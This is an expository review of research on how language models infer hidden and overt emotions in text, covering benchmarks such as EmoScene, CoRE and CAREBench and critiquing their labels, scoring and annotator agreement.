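Following the matrix helped more than following generic step-by-step instructions, which gave DeepSeek an accuracy of only 25.2%. Even with the matrix, DeepSeek identified the stance correctly only 51.0% of the time. Giving the model the correct stance helped further, which suggests that many errors come from failing to detect the implied feeling.

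Some of the improvement is automatic, however, because a model given the stance "veiled negative" can rule out joy without understanding the conversation. The same problem affects the purposes, where DeepSeek's accuracy rose from 45.9% with the matrix to 79.1% with the correct stance. The definitions overlap so much that "sarcastic negative" almost implies irony and "formulaic positive" almost implies politeness.

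Even with both correct labels, the models got more than half of the emotions wrong, but experts might not do much better. Zheng and colleagues had experts label 300 of the human-checked texts again and compared two of them with the official emotion labels. The agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.33 for one and 0.34 for the other. Kappa is

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

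If chance agreement was around 10%, these experts matched the official label only about 40% of the time. The 300 texts were probably harder than average, since the two labelling models had disagreed on them.

### Hidden emotions in short dialogues

In *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested nine models from 2025 on 60 short dialogues in which a speaker conceals an emotion. In one, Mary has discovered that her husband is secretly deleting his messages to an ex-girlfriend, and he claims he was only freeing up memory on his phone. Mary replies that he and his ex are chatting so happily and asks whether she should stay out of their way. The model has to identify the emotion behind her reply. The word "happily" is a misleading overt cue, because the official answer is dissatisfaction and anger.

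Language models drafted many of the items, and psychologists then selected and rewrote them. The models being tested chose from a list of 62 emotions, and an answer counted only if it matched the official one exactly. Another 60 items used the same list and scoring but had narrators who expressed their feelings openly. The table gives accuracy on both kinds of item for three of the tested models.

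| Model | Chinese, open | Chinese, hidden | English, open | English, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66.9% | 57.6% | 60.3% | 31.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.3% | 57.2% | 59.7% | 38.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 67.0% | 48.2% | 57.2% | 33.3% |

All nine models did worse on hidden emotions in both languages. About a third of the items of each kind had more than one correct emotion, so the answer format doesn't explain the difference. With only 60 items of each kind, a gap of ten points for one model could be due to chance, but the gaps in English ranged from 16 to 28 points.

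Lv and colleagues conclude that hidden emotion is a bottleneck for every model they tested, but the English results may partly reflect the answer key. They selected the 62 emotions for their relevance to Chinese emotional expression, and some distinctions between them may be less clear in English. In one dialogue, a senior employee calls a junior colleague's proposal immature, and the junior asks whether the senior employee has any specific suggestions. Most models answered "grievance", but the keyed answer is "aversion" or "dissatisfaction". Translating the items back into Chinese, as Lv and colleagues did, can catch changes in meaning, but finding out which labels English speakers would choose requires giving them the English items.

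### EmoScene: several emotions at once

*Emotion Entanglement and Bayesian Inference for Multi-Dimensional Emotion Understanding* (Kotaprolu, Maharaj and colleagues, 2026) introduces EmoScene, a dataset in which a text can have any number of emotions, including none. GPT-4o wrote 4,731 scenarios averaging 82 words. Three English instructors then judged whether the main character in each scenario felt each of eight emotions: anger, anticipation, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, surprise and trust. The majority decided each answer. In the final dataset, 60.9% of the scenarios have more than one emotion and 8.3% have none.

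The instructions told GPT-4o not to name the character's feelings but encouraged it to show emotion through physical signs. In one scenario, Pamela finds an old photo of herself with Jason. Her heart skips a beat, her palms become clammy, she chuckles and she sends him the picture. The labels are joy, surprise and trust. The chuckle is an overt cue even though the text never names a feeling. Descriptions of smiles and laughter are common in the dataset, and all seven models that Kotaprolu and colleagues tested were good at recognizing joy. They often missed trust, which usually has to be inferred from how people treat each other.

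The highest macro-F1 was 50.6%, and no model got all eight answers right for more than 25% of the scenarios. Accuracy on individual yes-or-no questions was higher, at 71% to 84%, but the average scenario has only 1.77 of the eight emotions, so a program that always answered "no" would score about 78%. Several results were lower than that. The models were small or old by late-2026 standards, so the scores are weak evidence of what the best current models can do.

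Kotaprolu and colleagues raised the scores without changing the models. Their method considers all 256 combinations of the eight answers and chooses the one with the highest value of

Σ Eᵢ log(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)) + α (Σ θᵢEᵢ + Σ θᵢⱼEᵢEⱼ)

where Eᵢ is 1 if the combination includes emotion i and 0 otherwise, and pᵢ is the model's probability for that emotion. The last sum runs over pairs of emotions. The θ terms reflect how common each emotion is in EmoScene and how often two emotions occur together, and α sets how much these frequencies count. Joy and sadness rarely occur together, for example, so their pair has a value of −2.64, which counts against any combination that includes both.

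When the models reasoned step by step, the method raised the average macro-F1 from 46.1% to 47.5%. But it relies on regularities in the dataset's labels, which might not hold elsewhere, and adds no information about the particular scenario. Kotaprolu and colleagues also calculated the frequencies from the whole dataset, including the test scenarios, and chose the α that gave each model its best score. This leakage probably had a small effect, because the formula has too few adjustable values to memorize thousands of scenarios.

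### Can a single label be correct?

Giving each tweet a single label is defensible because the label records a fact, which emotion word the writer typed. But another emotion may describe the feeling just as well. When Klinger and colleagues let the crowd workers name additional emotions that might apply, the original emotion was among the top two in 57% of cases.

Other answers are also reasonable for Mary. Her husband is secretly writing to an ex-girlfriend, and the list of 62 emotions includes jealousy, resentment and humiliation. Exact matching gives "jealousy" no more credit than "gratitude", although only "gratitude" clearly conflicts with the dialogue.

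Allowing several labels, as EmoScene does, works when a person feels several things at once, as Pamela does, but less well when the text leaves open how the person appraises the event. If Nadia fails her exam, one reader may assume that she blames herself and another that she blames the examiners. Marking both guilt and anger would suggest that she feels both, although each reader believes she feels only one. EmoScene's majority vote also hides such disagreements, since two "yes" votes out of three produce the same label as three.

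The correct emotion can also depend on culture. *Tears or Cheers?* (2026) uses situations that evoke different emotions in different cultures, but its prompts require the model to choose the one emotion that best matches. A single answer makes sense only if the culture is specified, because otherwise the same story can have two correct answers.

A broader label is easier to defend. In CUE-Bench, three experts agreed more about the stance (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.52) than about the emotion (0.31), on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. For specific emotions, a dataset could keep every annotator's answer and score a model by the share of annotators who chose the same emotion. If six out of ten annotators thought Mary was angry and four thought she was jealous, "anger" would earn 0.6, "jealousy" 0.4 and "gratitude" 0.

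## Prisoner's Dilemma stories with controlled outcomes and appraisals

Researchers can write a story, change one fact at a time, and use a psychological theory to predict how the emotion should change, instead of collecting texts and asking annotators to label them. Yeo and Jaidka did this with a game in which two people promise to cooperate and then secretly decide whether to keep the promise. Most of their stories never name the main character's emotion.

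### The game

The game comes from the British television show *Golden Balls*. In Yeo and Jaidka's story, John and Bill play for $10,000. Both firmly promise to split it, but each chooses "Split" or "Steal" in secret. The last column of the table lists the emotions Yeo and Jaidka's theory associates with each outcome for John.

| John | Bill | John wins | Emotions that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split | Split | $5,000 | Joy, relief, regret |
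| Split | Steal | $0 | Anger, disappointment, regret |
| Steal | Split | $10,000 | Joy, pride |
| Steal | Steal | $0 | Disappointment |

This is a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game theory problem in which each player can cooperate or defect. Houlihan, Ong and colleagues (2022) call it a "weak" version in *Reasoning about the antecedents of emotions*, because stealing never costs a player money but doesn't always win any. If Bill steals, John leaves with nothing, whatever he chose. If both split, John could have won another $5,000 by stealing, which may be why regret appears in the first row.

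Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2023) report in *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* that observers predict a player will feel joy, relief and gratitude when both players split, and disappointment, envy and contempt when the player splits but the other steals.

Houlihan and colleagues built a mathematical model of how observers reach these predictions. In the model, observers first use a player's choice to infer what he wants and expects, since the description they are given doesn't include his thoughts. Someone who splits, for example, seems less interested in money and more reluctant to take advantage of the other player. Observers then compare the result with those wants and expectations, and with what would have happened if either player had chosen differently. Suppose John was 80% sure that Bill would split, so he expected to win $4,000 on average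 (0.8 × $5,000). Winning nothing leaves him $4,000 short of his expectation and $5,000 short of what he would have won if Bill had kept his promise.

### One story in 48 versions

Yeo and Jaidka's version of the story gives the rules, the promise and the two choices. An optional sentence then states whether John thinks the outcome is fair, and another states whether he holds himself, Bill or both responsible. In one variant, John splits, Bill steals, and John thinks that the outcome is unfair and that Bill was mainly responsible, so appraisal theory predicts that John will feel anger.

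The model chooses which of six emotions John would most likely feel: happiness, regret, disappointment, relief, anger or pride. It then rates the intensity of each emotion on a three-point scale and answers questions about John's appraisals, including whether he got what he wanted.

With four outcomes, three fairness conditions and four accountability conditions, the story has 48 versions. Yeo and Jaidka also wrote it in two other settings. In one, two chief executives agree to share a $10 million AI venture and then each decide whether to cooperate or compete. In the other, Kelvin and Brenda have agreed to commit to their relationship, and each can either commit or "ghost" the other by disappearing. GPT-4 produced three wordings of each story to make the results less likely to depend on a particular phrase. This gives 48 versions × 3 settings × 3 wordings = 432 items.

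These items test forward emotion reasoning, from a situation to an emotion. Another 150 test backward emotion reasoning, from an emotion to the situation behind it. A backward item might state that John felt very angry but leave out what he and Bill chose, so the model has to infer their choices and John's appraisals. The backward items use the same six emotions and add two settings, climate and cybersecurity.

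### What an accuracy of 58% means

On the forward items, Gemma 7B chose the expected emotion 57.9% of the time, OpenAI's o3-mini 55.6%, Mistral 7B 54.0% and Llama 3.1 8B 52.0%. Random guessing among six emotions would score 16.7%. Yeo and Jaidka suggest o3-mini came second because its developers had optimized it for science and mathematics. But o3-mini trailed Gemma by only about ten of the 432 stories, and many of the stories are rewordings of each other, so the difference could easily be chance. All four models are also small or old by late-2026 standards.

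The expected emotions come from appraisal theory, and three of the four outcomes fit more than one emotion. The sentences about fairness and blame can narrow the choice, but the paper does not list a single correct emotion for each of the 48 versions. Yeo and Jaidka's comparison with chance assumes one correct answer per story. If any emotion in the table counted as correct, random guessing would score 37.5%. Under that rule, a program that always answered "disappointment" would score 50%, because Bill steals in half of the stories, and Llama's 52.0% would be only two points higher.

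### Unfairness and anger

Yeo and Jaidka also tested whether the intensity ratings changed with the outcome and the stated appraisals. Most of the interactions between outcome and fairness were statistically significant, meaning that the effect of one depended on the other. The models generally rated John angriest when he split and Bill stole. But when the story said that John thought the outcome was unfair, some models, including Gemma, rated him as very angry whatever he and Bill had chosen.

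Blame seemed to have little effect on the ratings. The theory predicts that John will be angriest if Bill betrays him and he holds Bill responsible, but the ratings did not show this pattern. Yeo and Jaidka also found no significant three-way interaction, which would have meant that the joint effect of outcome and fairness depended on whom John blamed.

They interpret these results using the distinction between fast, automatic thinking (System 1) and slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). In their view, the models mostly rely on fast heuristics, such as "unfair means angry", and do little to integrate the details of the situation.

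The ratings fit this interpretation, but they also fit others. An interaction between outcome and fairness suggests that the models combined two pieces of information. The missing three-way interaction is weak evidence against further integration, because each of the 48 versions has only nine stories and the ratings have only three levels. If a model already rates the betrayed John as "very angry", a sentence blaming Bill can't raise the rating. The sentence may also add little, since it comes right after the statement that Bill broke his promise.

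A more basic problem is that the word "unfair" states an appraisal that a reader would otherwise have to infer from the broken promise. Although "unfair" doesn't name an emotion, a model that has learned to associate it with "angry" can use it much like an overt cue. Only 36 of the 432 stories state neither appraisal. A separate score for those 36 would better test whether models can reason from covert cues, but Yeo and Jaidka report only the overall accuracy.

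Combining every outcome with every appraisal also produces some odd stories. In one, John breaks his promise, wins the whole $10,000 and thinks the outcome is unfair. Perhaps he feels guilty, but guilt is not among the options. If he believes he has been wronged, anger is a reasonable answer, so a high anger rating for this story isn't clearly a careless mistake.

The model o3-mini works through a problem before answering but still did no better than Gemma. This is another hint that hasty association was not the main cause of the errors, since o3-mini should otherwise have had an advantage. A more direct check would compare a model's explanation with a person's, as *CAREBench* (2026) does for personal stories.

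### Working back from the emotion

In the backward task, models tended to infer from anger, disappointment and regret alike that John had split and Bill had stolen. Yeo and Jaidka conclude that the models confuse anger with disappointment. But all three emotions fit that outcome in their table, and human observers also expect a betrayed player to be disappointed. A model could therefore distinguish anger from disappointment and still infer the same event from both.

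Both players stealing also leaves John with nothing, but the models rarely gave this answer, perhaps partly because they had to choose only one. In the real show, players split 53% of the time, and the two players' choices were independent. The chance that a given player splits and the other steals is therefore about 25% (0.53 × 0.47), and the chance that both steal is about 22% (0.47²). If disappointment is equally likely after either outcome, the best single guess for a disappointed player is always that he split and the other player stole, even though both stole in 47% of such cases. The models may not have learned these figures, but they could also assign a higher probability to one broken promise than to two.

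People have trouble recognizing the same outcome from the players' faces and gestures alone. In Houlihan and colleagues' 2022 study, observers who watched silent clips recognized it 15.9% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing.

The appraisal questions provide better evidence of a weakness. An angry John should usually blame Bill more than a regretful John, but Llama's blame ratings did not differ significantly between emotions. The other three models' ratings did differ, but the differences did not reliably match the theory. All four models were better at judging whether John had achieved his goal, which mostly requires telling pleasant emotions from unpleasant ones.

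### The missing comparisons

Yeo and Jaidka did not ask people to answer the same questions, so it is unclear whether 58% is a poor score. People might agree with the theory's answers 90% of the time or only 60%.

The dataset also has no matched condition with emotion words, so it cannot be used to measure how much overt cues inflate accuracy. Such a condition would repeat each forward story with one added sentence, such as "John is furious", and no other change. If a model's accuracy then rose from 55% to 95%, the overt cue would have added 40 percentage points on these stories. Comparing the models' scores on these stories with their scores on an ordinary emotion dataset would not isolate this effect, because the texts, labels and answer options would differ too.

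### Human answers instead of theoretical ones

Gandhi, Lynch and colleagues (2024) did collect human answers and reached a more favourable conclusion in *Human-like Affective Cognition in Foundation Models*. In one of their stories, Amy applies to a local state college and a private liberal arts college, and only one accepts her. She wants to go to the state college in half of the versions and the private one in the other half. The versions also differ in whether she thinks she can influence the decision.

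This design prevents a model from using the word "rejected" as a shortcut for judging whether Amy is pleased, because every version contains one acceptance and one rejection. The model has to compare the result with what she wanted. In the game show stories, by contrast, John's goal never changes, so a model can treat winning $10,000 as good news every time.

Gandhi and colleagues used a language model to write 20 background stories from a template. Ten vary the character's goal and sense of control, as Amy's story does, and ten vary whether the outcome is safe and whether the character expected it. Each story has eight versions and four questions, about the emotion, the outcome or either of the two appraisals, which makes 640 text questions. Adding a computer-generated face to each one produced another 640. A total of 567 people answered, with about 20 responses per question, and the majority's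 choice counted as the correct answer.

They had originally assigned the emotions from theory, as Yeo and Jaidka did. In the stories about safety and expectation, however, participants chose the theory's emotion only 41.49% of the time, while they agreed with the majority of other participants 69.38% of the time. Guessing would give 25%. If the answers for John and Bill have a similar problem, a model that judges John exactly as people do could still get a low score. Some of the errors in Yeo and Jaidka's results may therefore be disagreements between people and the theory.

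Gandhi and colleagues tested GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The table gives some of the results on the text questions. The "People" column shows how often individuals agreed with the majority of the others.

| What to infer | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion (goal and control stories) | 63.97% | Claude: 62.31% |
| Outcome (safety and expectation stories) | 76.10% | GPT-4: 90.38% |
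| Whether the character got what they wanted | 86.09% | GPT-4: 88.61% |
| Whether the character felt in control | 72.79% | Claude: 86.75% |
| Whether the outcome was safe | 70.31% | Claude: 60.93% |

A model can beat the human figure just by giving the most popular answer more consistently than a typical participant does, as with the tweets whose emotion word had been removed. The emotion question is also easier than it looks. Amy's four options are joyful, grateful, frustrated and disappointed, so a model that only works out whether she got her wish and then guesses between the two remaining emotions would be right about half the time.

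Asking the models to reason step by step raised their agreement with people by 6.9 percentage points on average. For GPT-4, agreement about whether the character got what they wanted rose from 71.14% to 88.61%. This lends some support to Yeo and Jaidka's view that models often answer by quick association. Yeo and Jaidka did not ask their models to reason step by step, so a simple follow-up would be to repeat their tests with that instruction.

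The questions with faces come close to the matched condition that the game stories lack. Each face displayed the emotion that the theory assigned, which added an overt cue to an otherwise identical story. Agreement on the emotion rose by 8.9 points with the faces. But the participants saw the faces too, so the majority answer may have changed along with the models' answers, and the increase does not cleanly measure the cue's effect. On the goal and control stories, Claude's agreement about the outcome fell from 87.01% to 73.14% with the faces.

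### CoRE: what appraisals models attach to each emotion

Bhattacharyya, Kuriabov and colleagues (2025) came to a less favourable conclusion in *Large language models show fragile cognitive reasoning about human emotions*. Their benchmark, CoRE, has 274 everyday scenarios covering 15 emotions. For each scenario, a model answers 17 questions about appraisals, such as how pleasant, fair or effortful the situation is, as if it were in the situation itself rather than judging someone like John or Amy. Bhattacharyya and colleagues then checked whether the ratings followed the patterns psychologists have found in people.

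| | Yeo and Jaidka | Gandhi and colleagues | Bhattacharyya and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | One game in several settings | 20 background stories | 274 everyday scenarios |
| Whose perspective | Another person's | Another person's | The model's own |
| Main task | Infer an emotion, outcome or appraisal | Infer an emotion, outcome or appraisal | Rate 17 appraisals |
| Standard of comparison | Appraisal theory | Majority of human participants | An earlier human study and appraisal theory |

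The six models in the 2025 study clearly separated pleasant emotions from unpleasant ones but were uneven at finer distinctions. A simple classifier using their ratings identified "challenge" well but did poorly on sadness, disgust and frustration. In most models' ratings, effort was closely tied to unpleasantness, whereas in people it was a separate and less important dimension. When asked directly which appraisal mattered most, the models almost never chose effort.

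Like Yeo and Jaidka, CoRE found a strong link between unfairness and anger, but in a much wider range of situations. Unfairness was by far the best predictor of anger in CoRE. Fairness accounted for little of the overall variation in most models' ratings, which can make the two studies seem contradictory.

The findings also conflict less with those of Gandhi and colleagues than the titles suggest, because the models look more humanlike when the test requires only broad distinctions. A model can correctly choose "disappointed" for Amy from four options and still give effort ratings that psychologists would not expect. When Bhattacharyya and colleagues grouped the 15 emotions into four broad categories by pleasantness and arousal, the ratings predicted the category much more reliably.

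Some of the evidence for fragility is open to interpretation. Bhattacharyya and colleagues asked the models to answer as people from the United States, Mexico, Nigeria, Denmark and Japan, and the ratings did not change significantly. They took this as a failure to represent cultural differences, but they had no ratings of the same scenarios from people in those countries, who might have largely agreed about everyday events.

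A 2026 revision of the paper, *Too Categorical to be Human*, uses eight newer models and new ratings from 72 people. It no longer describes the models as fragile, and finds that their ratings are stable across contexts but too uniform, with sharper boundaries between emotions than people draw.

The main prompts in the revision name the emotion and describe the scenario, so Bhattacharyya and colleagues also ran a version without the emotion word. The ratings for different emotions became less distinct, and the models assigned the wrong emotion 47% of the time. Some of the sharp boundaries between emotions therefore came from the overt cue. The 47% is harder to interpret because some of the 15 emotions, such as anger and frustration, are similar.

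## Personal stories annotated with the reasoning behind each emotion

John and Bill are invented characters, so there is no fact about how John felt when Bill stole the money. People who have lived through an event can report what they felt and the appraisals that led to it. In May 2026, Zhaoyue Sun and colleagues released *CAREBench*, a collection of 1,000 such reports from people in Britain and the United States. For 500 of the stories, five readers who didn't know the narrator also judged what the narrator had felt and why. Researchers can therefore check a model's answers against the narrator's and compare its mistakes with the readers' mistakes.

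### From a doctor's appointment to a set of emotions

In one story, a man goes with his wife to see a doctor about the pain she has had since giving birth six years earlier. Describing the birth makes them both cry. They leave with a promising diagnosis after years of trying, and the man feels "emotionally drained but also pleased".

Narrators told their stories by answering a chatbot's questions about what happened, what they wanted, how it made them feel and whether anything else mattered. GPT-4o combined the answers into a paragraph, keeping the narrator's wording where possible, and the narrator corrected the result. Narrators then explained their appraisals in their own words and rated 22 statements on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

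| Appraisal | Question to answer in writing | One of the statements to rate |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | How much did it matter, and why? | "This situation relates to my goals and plans." |
| Certainty | Did things go as you expected? | "I saw this situation coming." |
| Congruence | How did it help or hurt you? | "This situation is better than I expected." |
| Control | Did you feel in control, and why? | "Someone can handle this situation for me." |
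| Accountability | Who or what was most responsible? | "This situation is fair and deserved." |

On certainty, the man wrote that things went mostly as expected, although getting a diagnosis after six years was quite surprising. An explanation like this makes a rating easier to interpret. On its own, a middling score for "I saw this situation coming" could mean that he was unsure about the whole visit, or that he expected the difficult conversation but not the diagnosis.

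In the last step, narrators rated how positive and how negative the event felt and chose any number of labels from ten groups of positive emotions and ten of negative ones. The man could choose both "sad, downhearted, unhappy" and "hopeful, optimistic, encouraged". Of the 1,000 records, 456 include positive emotions and 771 include negative ones, so at least 227 include both.

The observers read only the story, without the narrator's explanations or ratings, and then went through the same steps. They tended to choose fewer emotions than the narrators and to overestimate how urgently the narrator needed to act.

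Narrators often name their emotions because the chatbot asks how the event left them feeling. "Pleased", for example, is an overt cue for the label "glad, happy, joyful". Narrators are less likely to say outright whom they blamed or what they expected, so the appraisal questions probably test reasoning from covert cues better than the emotion labels do.

### Models compared with human observers

Sun and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and four smaller models, two of which had extra training on counselling or emotion data. Each model had to answer as the narrator would. The table compares the two largest models with the observers, whose scores cover only the 500 stories they read.

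| Measure | Human observers | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appraisal error (lower is better) | 0.389 | 0.357 | 0.365 |
| Positive emotions, example-F1 | 0.615 | 0.490 | 0.556 |
| Positive emotions, micro-F1 | 0.525 | 0.535 | 0.517 |
| Negative emotions, example-F1 | 0.564 | 0.639 | 0.630 |
| Negative emotions, micro-F1 | 0.543 | 0.621 | 0.614 |

The appraisal error is the root mean square difference from the narrator's ratings, scaled so that the largest possible error is 1. Both models did slightly better than the observers, and PsyLLM, a small model trained on artificial counselling dialogues, had the lowest error, 0.349. But none of these errors is small, since a program that always answered "neither agree nor disagree" would have an error of 0.354 if narrators' ratings were spread evenly over the five points. Real ratings are less even for some statements. For example,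 nearly everyone agreed with "This situation matters to me", and Claude's error there was only 0.182. Still, a model can get a fairly low average error by giving cautious answers, without learning much about the narrator.

F1 for a single story is

2 × (labels chosen by both) / (labels chosen by the narrator + labels chosen by the model)

If the man chose four positive labels and a model predicted two of them and no others, the model would score 2 × 2 / (4 + 2), or 0.67. Example-F1 averages these scores over the stories, while micro-F1 pools the labels from all the stories and calculates one score.

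By example-F1, Claude and GPT-5.2 were both worse than the observers at positive emotions and better at negative ones. Sun and colleagues conclude that positive emotions are hard for all six models. But the gap on positive emotions nearly disappeared by micro-F1, with Claude slightly ahead of the observers and GPT-5.2 slightly behind. By macro-F1, which counts each emotion equally, both models were ahead.

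The two scores can differ greatly. Suppose a model matches all five positive labels in one story, and in another it chooses one wrong label where the narrator chose one. Its example-F1 is 0.5 and its micro-F1 is 0.83. Mistakes on stories with few positive emotions lower example-F1 more than micro-F1. Claude may have made such mistakes by overusing the label for love, closeness or trust. It found 77% of the cases in which narrators reported these emotions, but only 45% of its uses of the label were correct. GPT-5.2 had the opposite problem with hope, finding 32% of the hopeful narrators, compared with 60% for the observers.

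Two people also compared the explanations written by models and human observers with the narrators' own for 100 stories. They judged 57% of Claude's answers to be consistent with the narrator's, but only 45% of the human observers'. Asked to pick the single best answer, they chose the observer's 15.2% of the time and Claude's 14.9%. This difference means little because the two judges picked the same answer only 22% of the time. Sun and colleagues say that models fall short on appraisal reasoning, but the evidence for this is weak in Claude's case.

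The models' explanations can contradict the narrator. In the story about the doctor, Claude wrote that breaking down in tears "caught me off guard", although the man had said that the visit went much as expected. The human observer wrote only that the visit went well because they got a promising diagnosis, and the judges preferred that answer. A longer answer can match more of what the narrator said, but it also has more chances to contradict it.

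### Swapping the narrator's reasoning for an observer's

Sun and colleagues also tested whether the models' predictions depend on appraisals. They found stories for which the narrator and an observer had rated the same appraisal on opposite sides of the midpoint. They gave a model each story first with the narrator's explanation and then with the observer's. This is a counterfactual edit because only the interpretation of the event changes.

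Suppose Nadia rates "I am responsible for this situation" a 5 because she studied the wrong topics for an exam. An observer rates it a 2 and writes that the examiners set unfair questions. When the observer's explanation replaces Nadia's, a model that uses the explanation should lower its rating by about three points, while one that ignores it will give the same rating both times.

Across many such cases, changes in the ratings from Claude, GPT-5.2 and Qwen 3.5 9B correlated moderately to strongly with the differences between the two people's ratings on most appraisals. The correlations were weaker for PsyLLM and Llama 3.1 8B, and close to zero for EmoLLaMA, the model trained on emotion data. Most models also changed their predictions of how positive or negative the narrator felt, especially when the explanations differed on whether the event had helped or hurt.

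Llama and PsyLLM responded weakly to swapped explanations even though they had done well on other measures. Llama's example-F1 for negative emotions was 0.601, higher than the observers' 0.564, and PsyLLM had the lowest appraisal error. A model can score well and still respond weakly because the story alone often reveals the label. One narrator, whose basketball team lost a big game, wrote that he felt "upset and frustrated". Swapping his explanation leaves those words in place, so a model that relies on them will label the story correctly but hardly respond to the swap.

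A weak response to an observer's explanation can be correct, because the observer may have misunderstood the story. A strong response may be a reaction to particular words, as may have happened with "unfair" in the stories about John. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the test doesn't prove that a model reasons causally.

### When models write the reasoning themselves

Adding the narrator's explanations to the story reduced the appraisal error of all six models. But when Sun and colleagues gave the models explanations that the models had generated themselves, most did worse than with the story alone. The table shows the changes for the two largest models.

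| Added to the story | Claude, appraisal error | GPT-5.2, appraisal error | Claude, negative example-F1 | GPT-5.2, negative example-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrator's explanations | −0.019 | −0.022 | −0.009 | −0.003 |
| Model's own explanations | +0.017 | +0.011 | −0.055 | −0.103 |

When GPT-5.2 used its own explanations, its score for negative emotions fell from 0.630 to about 0.527, below the human observers' score. Llama was an exception on appraisals, where its error fell by 0.033, but its score for negative emotions also dropped.

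Sun and colleagues suspect that exaggeration is part of the cause. One parent had surprised the children with a trip to Disneyland Paris, but the airline cancelled the flight just before take-off. The parent explained that the trip "mattered a lot" because it was their first there. Claude wrote that it "mattered enormously", called the children's disappointment "devastating" and added, "I'd never felt so helpless." The story mentions anger and heartbreak but not helplessness. If Claude then reads its explanation while choosing labels, "helpless" becomes an overt cue that Claude itself added.

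Gandhi and colleagues found the opposite effect. Models agreed with people more often when asked to reason step by step about characters such as Amy. Their stories state what the character wants and what happens, which perhaps leaves the model less room to embellish than the real stories in *CAREBench* do.

### Short descriptions with the emotion words removed

An earlier dataset, Crowd-enVENT, has much shorter texts but hides the emotion words from its readers. For *Dimensional Modeling of Emotions in Text with Appraisal Theories*, Troiano, Oberländer and Klinger (2022) asked 2,379 people to complete sentences such as "I felt anger when…" and to rate 21 appraisals of the event. Their 6,600 descriptions average about 20 words. For 1,200 of them, five readers inferred the writer's emotion and appraisals after dots replaced the emotion words.

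In the first rounds, many writers described the same few kinds of event, such as a death for sadness or a passed exam for joy, so Troiano and colleagues gave later writers lists of topics to avoid. They wanted more varied appraisals, but the lists also made it harder for a model to use the topic as a shortcut. Some associations remained. For example, "spider" is among the most common nouns in the descriptions of fear.

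Readers chose the writer's emotion from 13 options 50% of the time, and two readers of the same text agreed with each other 52% of the time. If readers usually shared the same misreading, they would agree with each other much more often than with the writer. Observers may share misreadings of faces. In a study by the psychologist Paul Ekman that Troiano and colleagues cite, American observers reached 86% agreement on people's expressions but matched what those people had felt only 62% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

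The readers sometimes all misread a text in the same way. One writer was proud of having put together a funeral service for an aunt, but all five readers answered "sadness". If the readers had supplied the label, the dataset would have recorded "sadness" with perfect agreement. The numbering of the published examples implies that all five readers agreed with each other but not with the writer on about 52 texts, and that all five matched the writer on about 210.

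Short texts also leave out much of what a reader needs to infer appraisals. All five readers recognized the fear of someone "going in to hospital", but their appraisal ratings were far from the writer's. They couldn't know whether the writer was having an operation or visiting a relative. Longer texts may not solve this problem. The stories in *CAREBench* are almost five times as long, but the observers' error of 0.389 converts to about 1.56 points on the five-point scale, close to the readers' typical error of 1.57. This comparison is rough because the two datasets use different statements and events.

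### Clips rated in order and clips rated in a shuffled sequence

The order in which annotators receive the material can also change the labels. In *MuSE-ing on the Impact of Utterance Ordering On Crowdsourced Emotion Annotations*, Jaiswal, Aldeneh and colleagues (2019) recorded 28 people answering personal questions, such as what they would most regret not having told someone if they died that evening. Most of the speakers were recorded twice, during the university's exam period and after it. After each section of questions, the speakers rated their own valence and activation (also called arousal).

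The researchers cut the answers into 2,574 clips of about 12 seconds and had eight crowd workers rate each one. In one condition, workers heard clips from different speakers in shuffled order, and in the other they heard all the clips from one answer in their original order. In the table, a lower number means a closer match.

| | Valence, shuffled | Valence, in order | Activation, shuffled | Activation, in order |
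|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference from speakers' own ratings, exam period | 1.20 | 1.14 | 2.03 | 1.96 |
| Difference from speakers' own ratings, after exams | 1.20 | 1.12 | 1.82 | 1.67 |
| Disagreement among workers | 1.07 | 1.14 | 1.55 | 1.62 |
| Error of a model trained on the labels | 1.13 | 1.20 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

Workers who heard the clips in order gave ratings closer to the speakers' own, but agreed less with one another. A model predicted the valence labels more accurately when workers had heard the clips in shuffled order. It predicted the activation labels more accurately when workers had heard the clips in order, but that difference was not statistically significant.

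Jaiswal and colleagues offer an explanation for the valence result. The model received one clip at a time, as the workers in the shuffled condition effectively did. Labels made in order depend partly on what the speaker said earlier, which is covert evidence that the clip does not contain. When the model also received the four preceding clips, its activation error fell by 10.5% on the labels made in order and by 4.4% on the shuffled ones. Its valence error fell by 8.4% and 8.2%, respectively.

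A research team that chose its labelling method by the model's score might therefore pick valence labels further from what the speakers reported. The evidence for this is not strong, though, because the valence labels made in order were more spread out than the shuffled ones, with a standard deviation of 1.00 compared with 0.95, and errors tend to grow with the spread. Dividing each error by the corresponding standard deviation gives 1.20 for the labels made in order and 1.19 for the shuffled ones, so most of the apparent difference in difficulty disappears.

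The better match with speakers' own ratings may also have another explanation. Each speaker gave one rating for a whole section. Workers who heard the section in order may have given more uniform ratings, which could be closer to the speaker's single rating even if the workers judged individual moments no better.

### When disagreement is noise and when it is information

In the MuSE experiment, the condition with less agreement produced labels closer to the speakers' own, so low agreement does not necessarily mean bad labels. Chun, Sussman and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument in *CEI* about their 300 invented scenes, in which a speaker's words differ from what the speaker means. Three students labelled each scene with one of eight emotions. Their agreement was measured with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance as Cohen's kappa does but allows more than two annotators. It ranged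 from 0.25 for sarcasm to 0.06 for deflection, where a speaker changes the subject to avoid an uncomfortable topic. The result for deflection is statistically indistinguishable from chance.

In one scene, a sibling who keeps cancelling plans goes out again just before dinner. The speaker says, "Oh, it's fine, go ahead and go," and offers to cook again. The three students answered "sadness", "surprise" and "joy", and a fourth person settled on "sadness". The students chose three different emotions in 31.3% of the scenes, two of them agreed in 54.3%, and all three agreed in 14.3%.

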